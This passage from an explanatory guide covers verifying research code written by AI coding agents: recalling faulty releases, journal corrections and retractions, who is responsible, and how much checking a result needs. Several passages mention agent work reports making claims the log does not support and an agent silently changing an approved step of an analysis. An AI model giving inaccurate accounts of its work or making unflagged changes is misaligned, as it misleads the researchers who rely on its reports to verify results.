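1. Keep the faulty version. Label it as faulty, but don't delete or overwrite it, because others need it to confirm that it explains their numbers. The Python Package Index lets maintainers "yank" a release, which stops ordinary installations but leaves the release available to anyone who asks for that exact version.
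2. Write a test that fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one. Then look for the same mistake elsewhere, since an agent that forgot to convert units in one function may have forgotten in others.
3. List the affected releases, using the version history.
4. Find the affected results. Provenance records identify the group's own. For other people's, look at the packages that list this one as a requirement, search public code for a distinctive line, and search for papers that cite the package. This will miss some users, because many authors don't cite their software.
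5. Rerun each affected result with the old version, to confirm that it reproduces the published number. Then change only the faulty line and run it again. If the group updates other packages at the same time, it can't tell which change moved the result.
6. Tell the co-authors, the journal and the users. The users' warning shouldn't wait for the last rerun, because people are still installing the package.

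For the third step, two Git commands do most of the work.

```
git log -S "cos(dip)" --oneline -- thickness.py
git tag --contains BAD --no-contains FIX
```

The first command lists the saved versions that added or removed the faulty expression. BAD stands for the version that introduced the fault and FIX for the version that repaired it. The second command lists every labelled release that contains the fault but not the repair.

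The warning to users should let them work out whether they have a problem. For dipfix, it could read:

> Versions 1.0 to 1.0.2 treat dips in degrees as radians, so any thickness they calculated for a dip above zero is unreliable. Results may be too high or too low; at 25 degrees, they are 9% too high. Affected analyses need to be rerun with version 1.1. Any copies or rewrites of the function, and any of its output stored as test data, also need to be corrected. The corrected function must return 10.0 metres for a length of 20 metres and a dip of 60 degrees.

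The last two sentences are for aquimap's maintainers, who would otherwise see no reason to act on a bug in somebody else's package.

In November 2026 the US National Academies applied part of this procedure to their own report on correcting the scientific record. They paused its release because some references gave the wrong first names for authors. Staff then checked every citation and stated that the errors did not affect the relevance of the sources, according to the Academies' *Statement on Publication of New Report* (2026).

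### Correction or retraction

The authors report the fault, but the journal decides what kind of notice to publish. Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which revised its retraction guidelines in August 2025. Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance* summarizes the advice in an unofficial workflow. A small error that leaves the conclusions intact calls for a correction, and clear evidence that the findings are unreliable calls for a retraction. An expression of concern warns readers about a serious, credible problem that the journal can't yet resolve, for instance because the data are no longer available.

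Whether a correction is enough depends on what the paper concludes as well as on the size of the coding error. If the borehole paper is about where the bed gets thicker and thinner, a uniform error of 9% changes every number but not the conclusion, and a correction may be enough. If the paper concludes that the bed is worth mining because it is more than 19 metres thick, the same error reverses the finding. Journals also have different rules for when to issue a correction. The publisher MDPI's *Amending the Scientific Record* reserves corrections for errors that affect neither the results nor the conclusion, so even the paper about variation in thickness could be a borderline case.

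Sociology journals have been inconsistent about whether to retract or correct papers with errors. *Corrections and Retractions NAS remarks* (Cohen, 2025) lists cases since 2000. The *Journal of Health and Social Behavior* retracted the divorce study and republished it in corrected form. The *American Sociological Review* corrected two papers without retracting them after their authors found coding errors, although the results changed and only some of the hypotheses were still supported. The link to one of the two reanalyses no longer works, which is a good reason to put corrected code in a permanent archive.

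Retraction with republication suits many software faults, because the data are sound and the repaired code gives a usable answer. EditFast's *Corrections, retractions, and expressions of concern* notes that guidance from medical journal editors allows this remedy for honest errors.

The review article that averaged the coal estimates may also need correction. Under the criteria in Science Editor, a journal may retract a systematic review if its conclusions rely on work that has since been corrected or retracted. The coal paper's authors should therefore write to anyone who pooled their numbers, so that those reviewers can repeat the average with the new value and see whether their conclusion changes.

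If researchers hide an agent's role in writing their code, an honest mistake that would otherwise need only a correction could lead to a retraction. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE now lists undisclosed involvement of AI as a form of misrepresentation, which is a ground for retraction.

Journals are often slow to correct errors. *NASEM敦促学术期刊更快纠正错误* (文, 2026) gives a typical delay of about 2.4 years between publication and retraction, based on Retraction Watch's database. That figure includes the time before anyone noticed the problem, and journals rarely disclose when they first heard of it. COPE asks for notices "as soon as possible" but sets no deadline. The National Academies' *Corrections and Retractions* proposes that journals assess a concern within 4 weeks, publish a notice or be deciding the outcome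 by 12 weeks, and resolve most cases by 25 weeks.

Authors can shorten this considerably by sending the editor the faulty line of code, the old and new results, and a draft notice. Retraction Watch praised psychologists who retracted a paper three days after learning of a coding error.

### Who is responsible for the agent's line

The people who publish agent-written code are responsible for its errors. The Journal of Open Source Software holds submitting authors fully responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, however they produced it. This rule is also practical, because an agent can't answer an editor's letter next year or decide whether a conclusion still stands, and the session that produced the faulty line no longer exists.

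Authors can be responsible for correcting an error without being guilty of misconduct. The National Academies want journals to judge whether a paper is reliable separately from any misconduct investigation, which considers intent and culpability. According to 文, Randy Schekman, who chaired the committee behind the report, told *Nature* that it aims to make it psychologically easier to correct honest mistakes. If an agent's radian error got past reasonable checks, the authors made an honest mistake. If they wrote that they had validated the results against the cliff face, but had only copied that sentence from a work report, they also made a false statement about their own work. They could have learned that the statement was false by opening the agent's log.

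In the dipfix example, the dipfix group has to repair its package, warn users and correct the borehole paper. Aquimap's maintainers are responsible for their own copy, including the test that made their agent remove a correct line. The coal and aquifer teams have to rerun their analyses and contact their journals, even though they never wrote or saw the fault.

These duties are hard to enforce. C. K. Gunsalus, a research ethics specialist at the University of Illinois, welcomed the proposed deadlines but told *Nature* that some of the report's other advice, such as asking researchers to stand by their work after publication, repeats norms that have proved hard to put into practice. In research groups, the student who supervised the agent may graduate before anyone reports a bug, so a release should name a maintainer who expects to stay. That person should be able to run the tests and explain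 the 60-degree case without asking the agent.

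## How much checking a result needs

A group that applied every check described so far to every script would have little time left for research. As with the decision to delegate, the right amount of checking depends on what would happen if the code were wrong.

Research institutions already sort software by use. *Current practice in software development for computational neuroscience* (2012) proposed separate checklists for code that a referee will examine, private tools that produce publishable results, and public tools. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) sorts its software into application classes and matches quality measures to each class. Haupt's slides on the scheme, *Good practices for sustainable software development* (2021), assign small programs with outside users to class 1 and products critical to a department's success to class 3. Class 0 is for personal use, and the rest of its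 entry on the slide is blank.

The number of users is a poor guide to how much checking a program needs, though it is a good guide to how much maintenance it needs. RDMO's *application class*, a page from a data-management planning tool that adopts the DLR scheme, puts scripts that process data for a publication in class 0. The faulty line in the Oxford radiotherapy study was in that kind of script. The levels below are therefore based on what depends on the program's output.

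### Three levels of checking

| | Exploratory script | Main analysis of a paper | Package others will use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A sentence or two, including units | One page; a colleague reads it | The same, plus the range of valid inputs for each public function |
| Known answers | One, which the researcher works out by hand | At least one for each step behind a reported number; a person sets them | The same, plus difficult inputs and several settings, rerun at every change |
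| Review | The researcher looks at how the script treats missing data | A model from another company reads everything; a colleague reads the data preparation and the constants | The same for every change; a maintainer approves each release |
| Second calculation | None | A colleague recalculates the headline number from the specification | Reference code, an exact solution or simulated data |
| Work report | The researcher relies on none of its claims | The researcher checks every claim that supports the paper against the log | The maintainer checks every claim about tests |
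| Evidence to keep | The script, with "unchecked" printed on its output | Code version, data hash, tests, agent's log, and a note of who checked what | All of this in a permanent archive, plus a list of known faults |

The checks for an exploratory script take a few minutes. The main risk is that the script gradually becomes the main analysis without anyone deciding it should. Haupt warns on a slide that a program's class may change over time. A simple rule is to move the code up a level and run the checks it missed before any of its numbers enter a manuscript or a grant application. Printing "unchecked" on every figure makes the rule harder to forget.

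The main analysis needs at least two people, because the researcher who wrote the specification is less likely to notice its errors. It also needs a record of when each file changed. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (Barnes, 2026) describes an agent that changes the script for step 2 of an analysis after the researcher has approved the result of step 8. The approved result is then out of date, but nothing on the screen shows this.

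The geologist's group could stop after checking a script for a dip of 25 degrees, but a package needs wider tests because its users will run it on inputs that its developers never tried.

Barnes also proposes a six-level scale for the evidence a project keeps. The first three levels are version-controlled code with tests, public data with a statement on AI use, and instructions that let others reproduce the results exactly. The fourth adds the full history, including every prompt. At the fifth, the researcher rebuilds the analysis with a different agent and gets results within ranges published in advance. At the sixth, independent researchers confirm that they have done the same. A main analysis can reasonably stop at the third level. The scale measures how well people controlled the agent, not whether the science is right. Barnes notes that even a result at the top level may contain the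 same bugs from several agents.

### Fifty functions and two checks

The rates in this example are assumed. An agent writes 50 functions for a paper, and each has a 12% chance of being wrong, so the group should expect six faulty functions. An independent test catches 80% of faults, and a reviewer catches 90% of those the test missed.

Suppose first that the misses are independent, so a fault that escapes the test is no harder than any other for the reviewer to spot. The chance that a particular function has a fault that survives both checks is

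q = 0.12 × (1 − 0.80) × (1 − 0.90) = 0.0024

and the chance that at least one of the 50 functions has such a fault is

1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.9976⁵⁰ ≈ 0.11

Now suppose that a share s of the faults is invisible to both checks, perhaps because the test and the reviewer rely on the same mistaken specification. The checks work as before on the remaining faults, so

q = 0.12 × [s + (1 − s) × 0.20 × 0.10]

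With s = 0.285, the bracket is 0.285 + 0.715 × 0.02 = 0.2993 and q is 0.0359. The chance that at least one fault survives is then

1 − 0.9641⁵⁰ ≈ 0.84

The same two checks leave an 11% risk in one case and an 84% risk in the other. The next table shows what a third check would add.

| Checks, if 28.5% of faults are invisible to the first two | Share of faults that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
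|---|---|---|
| Test and reviewer | 29.9% | 84% |
| The same, plus a second reviewer with the same blind spots, who catches 90% of the other faults that remain | 28.6% | 83% |
| The same test and first reviewer, plus a different check that catches 80% of the invisible faults and no others | 7.1% | 35% |

The risk never falls below 82%, however many reviewers of the first kind the group adds, because none of them can detect the faults that matter. A different check helps a lot even if it catches nothing the test and the reviewer could have caught.

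The 28.5% figure comes from the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues and was not measured for this use. It counts only wrong submissions, and is the percentage of them that had an error in common with the agent's own tests. An independent test with an expected answer from outside the code would probably have caught many of these errors. The true share could be much lower for a group with good outside answers, and higher for a group with a mistaken specification. Even if only 5% of faults were invisible to both checks, the risk would still be 34%.

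The formula also assumes that faults in the 50 functions are independent. If one misunderstanding causes faults in several functions, fewer papers contain a fault, but those that do tend to contain several.

### More readings or a different check

The 90% assumed for the reviewer may also be too high. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested CrossAudit, a system Dong helped develop, in which a model from one company audits code written by a model from another. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, read 110 short, faulty programs that had passed the tests it could see but failed hidden ones. These faults, like those that reach the reviewer in the calculation, are the ones left after testing.

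One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight separate readings together caught 30.0%, but also flagged 16.0% of correct programs. If the reviewer in the calculation caught 30% instead of 90%, the chance of a surviving fault would be 57% even with no invisible faults. The reviewing agent in the X-ray astronomy trial missed only one planted defect, so the rate depends heavily on the code and the kind of fault.

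Auditors from three model families all missed 57 of the 110 programs. Two models that examined those 57 judged that in 44 of them, the written specification didn't settle what the hidden tests required. More readings are unlikely to help much with those 44, but a better specification might.

Dong then compared the model with scripted checks on scientific material. One script tested whether the numbers in a report matched the results file and the log. It flagged all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three places. The model caught 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000.

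Of 140 faulty data tables, a script based on each table's documentation caught 92, the model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The model missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows and all 20 with a shuffled column, because finding those faults means comparing many rows. But it caught a cell that had been converted to another unit, which gave an impossible average radius of 1.6 for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres. The files were small and Dong had inserted the faults, so the exact rates won't carry over to a laboratory's own data.

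Taking a majority vote among several agents' versions of the same program also gives less protection than it seems to. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues tested this with twelve models and 224 programming-contest problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026). A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was less than 30%.

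*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people separately wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The repeat ran 48 agent-written programs on a million inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points, when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles differ whenever the points form a triangle with an angle greater than 90 degrees.

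Voting still helped, reducing the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. The people in the 1986 experiment also made many of the same mistakes as one another, so a colleague's rewrite isn't fully independent either. A rewrite works best when the colleague starts from the raw data and the scientific question rather than the original specification.

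### Whether agents make research code better or worse

People who expect agents to improve research code point out that much of it is already poor. Most published R scripts in one large study failed on their first run, few scientists describe using a test suite, and a person wrote the most serious fault in the X-ray pipeline's trusted code. With agents, tests take so little effort to write that a lack of time is no longer much of an excuse for skipping them. In the finite element study, having one agent write a program and another test it cost about 77 cents per program on average.

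Automated reviewers are also improving quickly. In *ReproRepo* (2026), an OpenAI agent read machine learning papers and their code without running anything. For 93.3% of the papers from one major conference, it found at least one problem related to one that people had reported when trying to reproduce the work. That is a lenient standard, and the figure doesn't count false alarms, but few human referees read the code at all.

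Sceptics worry about the volume of generated code, scientists' understanding of it, and shared errors. An agent can write thousands of lines in the time a scientist needs for twenty, and every extra function adds another chance of a fault. In the illustration, writing 20 functions instead of 50 would lower the risk of a fault from 84% to 52%. Scientists may also understand the code less well when they accept many generated lines at once.

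Evidence from general software suggests that people may also be reading less of this code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined proposed code changes in shared projects. Of the agent-written changes that received a review, agents alone reviewed 58% and people alone reviewed 8%. For human-written changes in the same projects, people alone reviewed 25%. Agents also write tools that work on the task at hand but fail on new inputs. Zhou cites a benchmark in which 215 of 222 agent-written tools gave wrong results on every new input.

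Both sides can be right, because they count different things. If agents halved the number of faults per line but groups wrote four times as much code, the literature would contain twice as many faults. The dispute also depends on what researchers do with the time they save. Tests that take little effort to write and strong reviewers improve research code only if groups use them, and the optimists' evidence mostly shows what agents can do when somebody sets up the checks well.

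### Which comparisons exist

Direct comparisons of human-written and agent-written code come mainly from general software. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) compared 33,596 agent-written changes with 6,618 human-written ones. Functions, variables and other named elements added by agents disappeared from the code after a median of 3 days, compared with 34 days for those added by people. The paper attributes this difference to agents' focus on narrow tasks, though it could also mean that their code was worse. *What is the Difference Between Me and You* (2026) argues that earlier research has only partly answered whether the two kinds of code differ under comparable conditions. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) says that the long-term upkeep of AI-generated code is still poorly understood.

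For research code, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) comes closest to comparing agents with human programmers. It has agents reproduce the results of social science papers whose original code is available and averages about 5,600 lines per paper. This can show whether an agent reaches the same numbers as the human programmers, but not which of them makes more mistakes, because other researchers had already confirmed that the human code reproduced the published results. Ports such as the STAR rewrite have a similar limitation, since they treat the old program's output as correct.

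The most useful study not yet done is a randomised trial in which scientists are assigned to work with or without an agent. Everyone would get the same research tasks and the same total time, including checking, and outsiders would test the code for silent errors. A second study, also not yet done, would track published papers for several years and compare how often those with and without agent-written code need correcting. It would require reliable disclosure of agent use, which journals have only begun to demand.

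Until somebody does this work, nobody can say whether agents have raised or lowered the share of wrong results in science. Agents are likely to help where a group uses reference code, but they are more likely to do harm where an inexperienced researcher delegates data preparation to them and has nothing to compare the output with.

### When checking takes longer than writing

Barnes writes that an agent can produce thousands of working lines in minutes, but validating them can take days or weeks. Barnes considers it an open question whether an agent-run analysis takes more effort to verify than a human one. Zhou's four X-ray analyses cost between $35 and $377 in model fees, but Zhou hasn't measured how much effort it takes a person to verify one of the new tools.

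The objection is often overstated, because hand-written code needs checking too. The known answers, the clean rerun and the tracing of numbers take roughly the same time whoever wrote the code. Delegation therefore saves time only if

time to specify + time to understand the code + time to repair it < time to write it by hand

The figures in this example are invented.

| | Borehole function | New 2,000-line ecological model |
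|---|---|---|
| Specify | 10 minutes | 1 day |
| Understand the agent's code | 5 minutes | 8 days |
| Repair | 5 minutes | 3 days |
| Total with an agent | 20 minutes | 12 days |
| Write by hand | 30 minutes | 10 days |

Delegating the ecological model to an agent loses time because the model's author has to understand every assumption in it, and would gain that understanding by writing the code by hand. A sensible compromise is to write the central equations by hand and delegate the file handling and plots. A group that already has a strong reference can rely more on comparing outputs and less on reading the code. Two days is a long time to spend building a test suite for one figure, but it is reasonable for a program that will change every month for five years.

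### What a small group can drop first

A group that can't afford the full list for its main analysis can give things up in roughly this order.

1. Repeated readings by the same model. In Dong's study, the eighth reading caught less than two percentage points more of the faulty programs.
2. Full prompt transcripts and a second version by another agent. Barnes expects the highest level of evidence to be used mainly for extraordinary claims, such as life on another world.
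3. Targets for how much of the code the tests execute. Barnes recommends at least 95%, but one test that the wrong code would fail is worth more.
4. Planted defects, except in the code behind the headline number. An agent can write them quickly, but rerunning the tests for each one is slow.
5. Review of code that only draws numbers from other, checked code.
6. Functions that the paper doesn't need. Deleting them takes less time than checking them.

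Four checks should stay. Someone should work out a known answer without the agent, count the records before and after each step of data preparation, rerun the analysis in a clean copy, and trace each number in the abstract to its source. For the borehole script, these checks take perhaps an hour. If a group can't do them for a particular number, it can leave that number out of the paper.
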